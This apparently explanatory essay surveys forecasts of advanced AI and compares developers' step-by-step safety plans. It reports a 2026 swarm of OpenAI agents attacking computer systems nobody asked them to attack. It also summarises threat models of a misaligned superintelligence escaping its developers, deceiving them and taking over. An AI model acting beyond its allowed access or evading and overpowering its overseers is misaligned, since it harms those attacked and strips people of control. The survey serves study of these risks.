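If someone drops a 20-gram ice cube into 200 grams of water at 30°C, nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. But a school physics student can predict that the ice will melt and the water will settle at about 20°C, ignoring heat exchanged with the glass and air. The shape of the cube makes no difference, because nearly every arrangement of the molecules with the right total energy is ordinary water at that temperature.

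The forecast still depends on some facts about the start. A 200-gram block of ice in the same water would not melt completely, because the water would reach freezing point after melting about 75 grams of it. A forecaster therefore has to know both that a system will settle down and which facts determine where it settles.

A novice who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be just as sure that she will lose, but for a different reason. Stockfish searches for moves that lead to checkmate and adjusts to whatever she does. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky similarly wrote that he could predict the result of Garry Kasparov's game because he knew what Kasparov wanted and thought him strong enough to get it. He also imagined a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He could predict where they would end up even though he could not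 predict any of the turns.

These forecasts depend on knowing the goal. Knowing that a friend is an excellent driver doesn't help predict where he will end up if he might be heading for either the airport or the beach. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point in the online supplement to their book. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a part of that supplement, argues that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, because there is only one world to predict, but two minds that are extremely good at steering the world will often steer it to different places. Forecasting the outcome of superintelligence without knowing its goals therefore requires a further argument that most goals lead to the same result.

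### From unknown goals to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares offer such an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, describes most of the steps:

1. Someone will build superintelligence eventually, unless people prevent it. Some companies are openly trying to, they expect to profit from it, and nothing in physics rules it out.
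2. Engineers do not write these systems line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave.
3. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals, in the same sense that Stockfish "wants" to win.
4. The goals will not be the ones the engineers intended. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, but those people turned out to crave ice cream.
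5. Most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and people would not survive most transformations.
6. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win, because it could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

The fifth step makes the outcome independent of the goal. In a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares said that the AI would not need to hate anyone, because people can live only within a very narrow range of conditions. For example, an AI with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of covering the planet with statues would both have uses for more energy and raw materials. The worlds they made would have little in common except the absence of people. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore predicting only one feature of the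 outcome, much as a physicist predicts the temperature of water but not the position of each molecule.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not claim to know the path. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. In *Resources for Part II*, they say that this story "isn't a prediction", since a few plausible choices by the storyteller make the whole sequence unlikely. For example, a story with ten turning points, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true. They do think the outcome is predictable, and count it as one of the easy calls in the book's introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". At several points in the story they describe alternatives, to show that these end badly too. But they chose the alternatives themselves, so the story can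 only illustrate their claim.

Kraus doubts the fourth and sixth steps. Unlike natural selection, engineers can pause the process, test the system and change it. They may also be able to use AI to work on alignment, which means getting an AI's goals to match what people want. In a conflict, intelligence is not the same as power. Developers could have other AI systems monitor a suspicious one, and there might be billions of capable AI agents by then, some of which could oppose a takeover.

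In reply to these objections, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI could help researchers see inside a system, but they say that seeing a problem is different from fixing it. They think any AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. They also argue that people would not know how to keep the other AI agents on their side, so the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

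Kraus also thinks that the world would react before superintelligence arrived. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and there is no meaningful regulation. Kraus considers this unrealistic even by the standards of 2025, when the European Union already had an AI law. People would probably pay more attention than they do in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity responds badly to shocks, and they could still be right that this attention will not be enough.

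Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. It is hard to get a number that high from an argument with several uncertain steps. Suppose someone thinks it 80 percent likely that alignment will fail, 80 percent likely that a misaligned AI would then win, and 80 percent likely that nothing would stop its development first. The chance of extinction is about 51 percent if these are independent, and could be higher if they are closely linked, but never above 80 percent. To reach 99.5 percent with independent steps, this person would have to be more than 99.8 percent sure of each one. Much of the support for steps four and six comes from analogies with evolution and past wars, which can justify a good deal of worry but not that much confidence.

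The prediction is also conditional on humanity not intervening. In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear whether any important obstacles remain. Researchers have overcome earlier ones, such as recognising images in 2012 and playing Go in 2016, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they will probably overcome the next "unless and until humanity steps in". They want humanity to do so through an international treaty.

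### Full automation as the valley floor

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, think such a treaty could only delay AI that does virtually every human job. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed which technologies people will develop and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

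Proponents' main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that now produces the world's aluminium. In 1937, Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each ran a jet engine, about a month apart. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone on 14 February 1876, the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing almost the same device. The sociologist Robert K. Merton concluded that such multiple discoveries are normal in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. The writer Kevin Kelly assembled a similar list in *Progression of the Inevitable*, including the electric telegraph, photography and logarithms.

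Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in whole societies. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, taxes, nobles and professional armies. The researchers take this to mean that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

They then explain why some technologies seem to have been stopped. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to prevent it. Human cloning has been possible for only about a generation, and it would take decades at least to give anyone a competitive advantage. AI would give its users a large advantage quickly, so a country that refused it would fall behind. Using AI only to help workers would not be enough either,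 because a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago disputes the historical evidence. Mesoamerican societies put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, even though they built roads and could have made handcarts. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out such cases, as well as everything that people could have invented but never did. The lists are good evidence that once many people are trying to build something and the parts are available, someone will soon succeed. AI research today meets both conditions, so the lists give the most support to Barnett and colleagues' claim that highly capable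 AI will be hard to prevent.

History supports Barnett and colleagues less well on where that AI will lead. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed many of the same things, but the Spanish conquered the Aztecs within a few years of contact. Someone who knew in 1500 that both societies would have armies, taxes and nobles would still have missed the conquest, the outcome that mattered most to the people living there. Nuclear weapons also fit the theory only partly. Several countries have built them, but most have not, and nobody has used them in war since 1945. Barnett and colleagues can fairly answer that a few determined builders are enough to make a technology exist, but what the world is like afterwards depends a great deal on who those builders are and what everyone else does.

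Drago's other example is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with fossil fuels on cost, but it now can, because governments and investors who were worried about the climate paid to develop it. He thinks people could do the same for AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. He also complains that the theory of Barnett and colleagues cannot be tested, because if people give up a technology, Barnett and colleagues can always say its advantages must have been too small or too slow. They do name a condition, a quick and overwhelming advantage, but it would be a much better test if they had said beforehand how quick and how large the advantage must be.

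### A limit on intelligence

Universal AI, the endpoint described by Genewein and colleagues, is a mathematical ideal. It starts from a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the report's authors. They measure an agent by how well it does on average across all the tasks that a computer could in principle simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

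Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment μ, which is a world together with a task. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward there, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

Hutter's AIXI is the agent with the highest possible average score, although other agents can beat it at particular tasks. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with simpler ones more likely. It updates those probabilities with each observation and always chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. No computer could carry out this calculation, so real systems can only approximate AIXI, and the simplest approximations need enormous increases in computing power for small gains.

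This limit gives a direction in which AI could keep improving, but it does not show what an AI near the limit would do. AIXI takes its reward as given, so an agent rewarded for curing diseases and one rewarded for winning wars could both be close to universal AI, with very different effects on the people living alongside them. The theory also doesn't specify how many such systems there would be or who would control them. Genewein and colleagues mention several possible societies of superintelligences, including a single tightly coordinated collective, a market of specialists, and a virtual world whose inhabitants deal with the physical one mainly to get more computing power. They leave the question of how thriving humans would fit in outside their report's scope.

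Hard limits on what any intelligence can do are less useful than they seem for predicting what advanced AI could achieve. Even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search too many positions, but the chess engine Stockfish can beat every human player without perfect play. Genewein and colleagues think the known limits do not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate.

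They describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could keep adding computing power and data, or researchers could find a fundamentally new method. Many AGI systems could divide up work as companies do and become superintelligent as a group, even if no single system was. AI could also speed up the research that improves AI, as in Good's intelligence explosion. All of these could happen together, so blocking one would not necessarily prevent superintelligence.

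Each pathway also has possible frictions. Developers may run out of good training data, or of money, chips and energy. Neural networks may not be enough. Research may get harder, as it has for computer chips, where keeping up the pace of progress takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form new basic concepts, and people may be unable to evaluate abilities beyond their own. Governments may slow AI down deliberately, perhaps after an accident. Each friction has a possible answer. If research gets harder, for example, a company could run 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within weeks, while training that many people would take years. Genewein and colleagues treat the size of every friction as an open question. They describe a range of routes and do not claim that AI must follow any of them to the end.

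### One valley or several

A claim that the endpoint is predictable needs a reason why most paths lead to it. Universal AI offers no such reason for society. Yudkowsky and Soares's reason is that resources are useful for almost any goal, while Barnett and colleagues' reason is competition. Their predictions are partly compatible, since an economy could become fully automated shortly before everyone died. But Barnett and colleagues expect people to be alive to enjoy longer lives and better medicine, and their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) directly attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book. At least one of these easy calls must be wrong, so finding an outcome obvious is not good evidence that it will happen.

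The most developed argument for a single outcome is based on competition between states. Genewein and colleagues describe work by their co-author Allan Dafoe on how this rivalry selects for technologies that bring wealth and power. States that adopt them tend to survive and grow, while those that refuse tend to lose influence, whatever the effects on human welfare. This would push many societies in the same direction without anyone planning it, but only until a lasting agreement or a decisive victory ended the rivalry.

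There may also be several stable outcomes. Rain falling a few metres apart on either side of a mountain ridge can end up in different seas, although all of it runs downhill. Drago suggests how this might happen with AI. As long as most people earn wages, they can pay for tools that make them more productive, so companies have a reason to build those tools. If AI replaces enough workers first, that market shrinks, and full automation becomes harder to reverse. Small early choices could then decide which outcome lasts, even if economic incentives were equally strong in both cases.

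Chess is a poor guide to where advanced AI leads because it has exactly two players and its rules allow only three results. A novice can be confident of losing to Stockfish partly because the rules define the sides and what counts as winning. People and AI systems may not form two opposing sides, and it is unclear what winning would mean if they did. For example, an AI could gain most of the world's wealth without killing anyone.

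### Believing that AI is inevitable

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that predictions about where AI leads depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but use different models, while strong sceptics think such forecasts are not worth making. Vinge is a strong transformationalist, even though he thought the world after the Singularity would be unknowable. In 1983 he wrote that the Singularity's arrival was more certain than how it would come about.

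Fisher and Severini pick out three questions that divide the camps:

- whether intelligence is possible without biology, and whether people could recognise it;
- how far into the future anyone can sensibly forecast technology;
- whether innovation will outpace the bottlenecks that hold it back.

Progress will accelerate if innovation grows faster than bottlenecks, stay steady if the two grow together, and stagnate if bottlenecks grow faster. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects acceleration. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that new ones keep taking over, so overall progress stays exponential. Theodore Modis, his long-standing critic, thinks that overall progress will level off too. Fisher and Severini point out that Modis's method has its own problems. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at about 72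 percent, but in the United States it has since passed 90 percent.

They say that science cannot settle these three questions, which is too strong for the first, at least where it concerns what machines can do. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's doubt that systems that learn from people will do better than people, but by 2026 AI systems were proving mathematical results that human experts had tried and failed to prove. Such evidence bears much less on the other two questions, and not at all on whether the resulting society will be a good one.

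Their most important point is that believing AGI is inevitable can make it so. If companies and governments think that someone is bound to build AGI, each has a reason to build it first. Suppose two developers can each race or go slowly. If both go slowly, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each developer does best by matching its rival, so both going slowly and both racing are stable outcomes. A developer expects to do better by racing only if it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of racing. An essay that persuaded both developers that a race was unavoidable could therefore start one.

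Barnett and colleagues would dispute the numbers. If racing alone were worth 5 points instead of 3, each developer would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the race would not depend on belief. They think AI offers this kind of advantage, and that people can only choose whether to hasten automation or wait for others to bring it about. Drago finds it suspicious that their essay ends with a job advertisement, since an inevitable technology should not need recruits. But someone can believe a technology is inevitable and still want it sooner. If automation will bring new medical treatments, getting them ten years earlier could save people who would otherwise die waiting.

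In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, there is nothing to gain from winning the race to superintelligence, because whoever builds it dies along with everyone else. A developer who believed this would have no reason to race, even against a rival who was already racing.

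## The view that developers should take one step at a time and learn from each

Alan Turing ended *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, by saying that we can see only "a short distance ahead" but can see plenty there that needs to be done. Many AI developers still plan this way. They think they can manage without knowing the endpoint if they move in small steps and correct their mistakes as they go.

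Some developers decline to discuss a long-term goal and set engineering or business goals for the next few years. Others, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, openly aim for AGI or superintelligence but plan only the next steps in detail.

### Developers who leave the destination alone

The programmer John Carmack started a company in 2022 to build AGI. In early 2023 he told the magazine Dallas Innovates that he was a nuts-and-bolts person. He said that when he ran a rocket company he had talked about which bolts to use, not about colonising Mars, and that he didn't want to make grand speeches about AGI either. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company announcing it had reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real test was whether AI could get the world economy growing at 10 percent. That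 growth rate is a demanding goal, but it doesn't specify who would receive the extra wealth or what people would do all day.

Others have argued that it is too early to worry about where AI leads. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet in 1930, and engineers made them extremely reliable once they had some to work on. LeCun's comparison is better because he accepts that human-level AI will be built and claims only that nobody can make a design safe before it exists.

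These positions can change quickly, and a company that declines to discuss a long-term goal may still be working toward one. In November 2025, nine months after Nadella's interview, Microsoft set up a team to build what it calls humanist superintelligence.

Less prominent researchers are often unsure that advanced AI will turn out well. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

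Developers may not feel responsible for such outcomes. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often felt that the questions in ethical guidelines were not theirs to answer, or that they had no power to act on the answers. Modern AI products combine software made by many different people, so each engineer could assume that someone earlier or later in the process was responsible. Someone who writes a general image-recognition tool, for example, may not know whether a customer will use it on medical scans or on crowds. The interviews were about harm from present-day products. Many more people will contribute to the long-run effects of AI than to any one product, so engineers probably feel even less responsible for those effects.

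### Carlini's wide error bars

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) explained more fully why a developer might not commit to one forecast. He would not be surprised if, within three to five years, language models did most economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if they merely became cheaper and better in ordinary ways. He expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either extreme.

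Carlini distrusts people who say that language models will soon hit a limit. Physics explains why nobody can reach the Moon by building taller towers or better hot-air balloons, but no known law limits language models in that way. People have proposed limits anyway, and the models have kept exceeding them. Around 2021, Carlini himself was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs, and he now says he was wrong.

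He is also wary of people who assume that progress will continue. NASA received 0.1 percent of the US federal budget when it began in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, and someone extrapolating in the mid-1960s might well have expected cities on the Moon. Within about five years the share had halved, and it never recovered. Language models have also advanced through fast-rising spending. The most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. If investors lose patience, progress could stall even without a technical obstacle.

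Carlini advised people to write down something they think language models will never do, and to change their minds if the models do it. The last barrier he could think of was creating new knowledge. AI's recent mathematical proofs have done that, so anyone who chose this barrier in March 2025 should have changed their mind by now. Carlini's error bars cover what the models will be able to do within about five years. They would have to be wider to cover what sort of world follows.

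### Why build in order to learn

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a more careful version of LeCun's turbojet argument. There are too many possible AI systems, ways for them to fail and ways to prevent the failures for anyone to work through by reasoning alone. People who try may spend years on problems that never arise and miss the ones that do. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. And some of the worst problems, such as a system that deliberately deceives its developers, may not appear until systems are nearly as capable as people.

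By releasing a system to the public, developers learn things they would not learn in the laboratory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that a company may not notice something its model can do, but that its users collectively probably will.

Society can also learn from each step. In a 2023 statement of its plans, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people time to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy, pass laws and work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. A school, for example, can write better rules about homework after its pupils have used chatbots for a year than before any of them has seen one. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without such experience.

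Supporters of this approach admit that it has a drawback. If safety researchers need the most advanced models, somebody has to build them, and a company that does so for the sake of safety may speed up the race it is worried about. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off and chose to build the models.

### OpenAI and iterative deployment

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that releasing less powerful systems first was the way to avoid situations in which people have only "one shot to get it right". Two years later, it wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it used to expect a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Before such a moment, it could only practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and gives this as its reason for iterative deployment.

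One of OpenAI's principles is "embracing uncertainty". The company tests a model before release, watches how people use and misuse it, and uses the results to design safeguards for the next model, rather than working backwards from an imagined end state. It describes what it learns from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. If a future model were too dangerous to release widely, OpenAI might restrict it to trusted users or release only what the model had made, such as the design of a new drug.

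OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the strategy in *Our principles* (2026). He wrote that society has to deal with each level of AI capability in turn, and that this takes time because society and technology "co-evolve". He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

Learning from each step takes time, which is a weak point in the argument. OpenAI's idea of continuity concerns the size of the steps, not how quickly they follow one another. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and expects the change to begin within a few years. A staff writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), not speaking for the whole institute, objected in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*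 that smooth progress is no comfort if it leads somewhere terrible very fast. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He was not convinced that OpenAI's future models would differ so little from one another.

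### What happened with GPT-2

OpenAI cites its handling of GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking. GPT-2 was a language model from February 2019 that could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released a partial version, and released the rest months later. It now says it was too cautious because it expected AGI to arrive in one jump.

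Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the decision and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. Nolan quotes his view that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since the company released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage said none of the caution came from a belief that AGI would be sudden. He worried more about the lesson readers might draw. He thought that if the company treats past caution as an error, people who raise concerns will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acts, which he considered a very dangerous attitude for advanced AI.

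Brundage seems to be right about the history. Altman wrote a year later that OpenAI had been nervous because it was unsure how GPT-2 would affect society, and that this led it to discover iterative deployment. He did not mention any belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He traced the present strategy to GPT-2, which the company had earlier described as the opposite of that strategy.

Altman still called the worry "misplaced" in retrospect, and the disagreement remains on that point. A precaution can be right even if the harm never comes. Suppose there had been a 5 percent chance that criminals would find a serious use for GPT-2. A delay of a few months would have looked unnecessary afterwards 95 percent of the time, but it might still have been worth it. In the same essay, Altman also commits OpenAI to erring on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relaxing as evidence comes in.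 That is close to what Brundage was asking for, and fairly close to what the company did in 2019.

### Google DeepMind's "anytime" plan

Shah and colleagues set out in more detail what a developer has to believe for step-by-step planning to make sense. Their plan covers systems up to the level of the best 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI. It rests on five assumptions, each with a consequence for safety work:

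- Developers will go on building AI as they do now, through learning and search with ever more computing power and data. Safety methods should therefore fit present ways of training.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. People will need the help of AI to supervise it.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. Safeguards have to be ready at short notice.
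- AI may speed up the research that improves AI. Safety research will have to speed up as well.
- Capability will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. Developers can therefore test their methods as they go and correct them.

Computer scientists call an algorithm "anytime" if it gives a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, and a better one if it runs longer. Shah and colleagues apply the word to their safety plan because they want a company to be able to put it into effect quickly whenever it becomes necessary. They therefore leave out deeper theoretical work that might give stronger guarantees but take many years. Samuel Albanie, one of the group, told the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that DeepMind still keeps some variety in its research, since AGI may also take much longer to arrive.

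The plan looks about five years ahead, and Albanie thought it highly likely that the company would replan within that time. Filan suggested a rough way to judge how long the first assumption will hold. Suppose that the present way of building AI has lasted 12 years and that we know nothing else about its prospects. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace then gives the chance that it will last another k years as

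(12 + 1) / (12 + k + 1).

The rule gives 13/18, or about 72 percent, for five years and about 21 percent for fifty. It ignores everything specific to AI, but it shows why a developer might plan for 2030 and not for 2075.

For the possible speed-up, Shah and colleagues use a model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, c. Then

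dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1.

Here λ measures how much extra research effort helps, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and θ is a constant. Progress accelerates, as in Good's intelligence explosion, if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 13 percent less time than the one before when r is 1.2, and about 13 percent more when r is 0.83.

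The 0.83 figure is an estimate for computer chess, the field with the best data, and its standard error of 0.15 means that the true value could easily be 1 or more. Estimates for other kinds of software are mostly above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The model also overstates the likelihood of an explosion by leaving out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and understates it by holding the total supply of computing power fixed. Shah and colleagues concluded only that runaway progress is plausible enough to plan for. In surveys since 2016, most AI researchers have given at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task.

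This seems to clash with the assumption that progress is smooth. Filan was confused by it at first, since it is hard to see how anyone could test, learn and adjust if everything happened within a few months. Shah and colleagues measure smoothness against the effort that goes into AI, not calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years' work in one, AI could improve by ten years' worth in that year without a jump in their sense. They hope that automated safety researchers would also do ten years' work in that time. They expect AI to help both kinds of research about equally at first, but say it is hard to predict which will gain more in the longer run.

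Developing AI one step at a time can still work if some improvements are sudden, as long as these jumps are rare, each affects only one narrow ability, and none takes a model from useless to reliable at a task in one go. Much depends on whether AI has developed this way.

The assumption of smoothness also lets Shah and colleagues put off some problems. They do not try to deal with superintelligence, because they do not yet know what it could do. They hope to handle it later through what they call bootstrapping, in which each generation of well-aligned AI helps to align the next, better than people could. They admit that this requires a first generation that really is aligned. Safeguards that only stop a badly aligned system from doing severe harm would not make it a trustworthy researcher.

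They also considered what would happen if they were wrong. If present methods stopped producing progress, much of their research would lose its purpose, but much of the danger would also go away. If a completely new way of building AI took over, many of their plans would no longer fit and they would have to start again.

### Anthropic's scenarios and thresholds

In 2023, Anthropic planned for three scenarios at once. In the optimistic one, existing methods are nearly enough to make AI safe, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic expected its work to matter most in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, its job would be to collect evidence of the danger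 and warn others.

The company did not know which scenario it was in, so it tried to choose research that would be useful in all of them. It develops ways to make AI safer and ways to measure how safe AI is. If attempts to make AI safer keep failing, that is evidence for the pessimistic scenario, and the safety measurements would help convince other people of that.

Learning from each step is difficult because, as Anthropic acknowledged, the most pessimistic world may look like the optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic world a 20 percent chance. If models at today's level would be equally likely to behave well in either world, their good behaviour should not change her estimate. If good behaviour had a 90 percent chance in the safer worlds and a 60 percent chance in the pessimistic one, her estimate should fall only to about 14 percent. Anthropic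 responded by acting as if it might be in the pessimistic world until it had good evidence that it was not.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets out in advance four capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to invent new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research, especially AI research.

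Part of the research threshold is that the rate of progress doubles, plausibly in part because research has been automated. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development in the company and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. It also plans to test its models' alignment regularly, do ambitious security research, and publish risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

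On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what the company had observed from current models. A day earlier Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, but they show that a company moving step by step still needs forecasts, at least of its own next step. Shah and colleagues also accept this need, and they treat smooth progress as a reason to trust short extrapolations.

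Anthropic has changed what its thresholds require it to do. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if the model was well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. It replaced that version in February, after more than two years' experience with the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. The policy's stated reason is that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

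That is a serious argument, and step-by-step planning is supposed to involve revising a policy in light of experience. But such revisions also weaken the policy as a safeguard. A threshold set in advance is useful because it binds a company when the company would most like to continue, and it is much less binding if the company can change the consequences before reaching it.

### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

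MIRI's writer accepts that nobody knows whether AI will cause human extinction, but draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's. If there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, the writer argues, people should wait until they know how to build it without that result. Science does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that may kill them, and theories supported by past observation can also guide decisions. As an example, the writer says that more intelligent creatures have an advantage over less intelligent ones, citing the last 50,000 years of life on Earth as evidence. The essay compares OpenAI's language to a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 oil company advertisement, both of which used scientific uncertainty to play down the harm their products might do.

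The essay also criticizes the hope that AI will solve alignment. OpenAI believes it can use greater intelligence to align superintelligence, though it says nobody has proved this. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's writer thinks an AI able to do this might already be too dangerous, and adds that developers would have to solve alignment before they could build one that reliably tries to do it. The same argument applies to Google DeepMind's bootstrapping. The writer thinks the burden of proof lies with the company that wants to build the dangerous AI.

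A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that jumping straight to superintelligence would carry a 20 percent risk of an irreversible disaster. If developers take ten steps instead and what they learn keeps the risk of each down to 1 percent, the total risk is about 10 percent, half that of the jump. If each step carries a 3 percent risk, the total is about 26 percent, which is worse than the jump. Small steps help only if people learn fast enough from each one. If waiting could bring the total down to 2 percent, it would be safer than either, as long as nobody else went ahead in the meantime.

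Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has answered that for a long time waiting would have taught people very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thinks extra time is now worth having.

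Events in 2026 also changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He therefore called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of some other large AI companies supported the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

Amodei's argument is a good reply to people who wanted a pause in 2023, but because each new model is likely to be better to study than the last, the same reasoning could always justify building one more before stopping to study. The argument also needs some judgement about when the existing models are good enough to study and the next one is too dangerous. Amodei thinks the time to slow down has come, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian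 states might build AI first and because the benefits are so large. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice, and that with the right choices they can make it very small.

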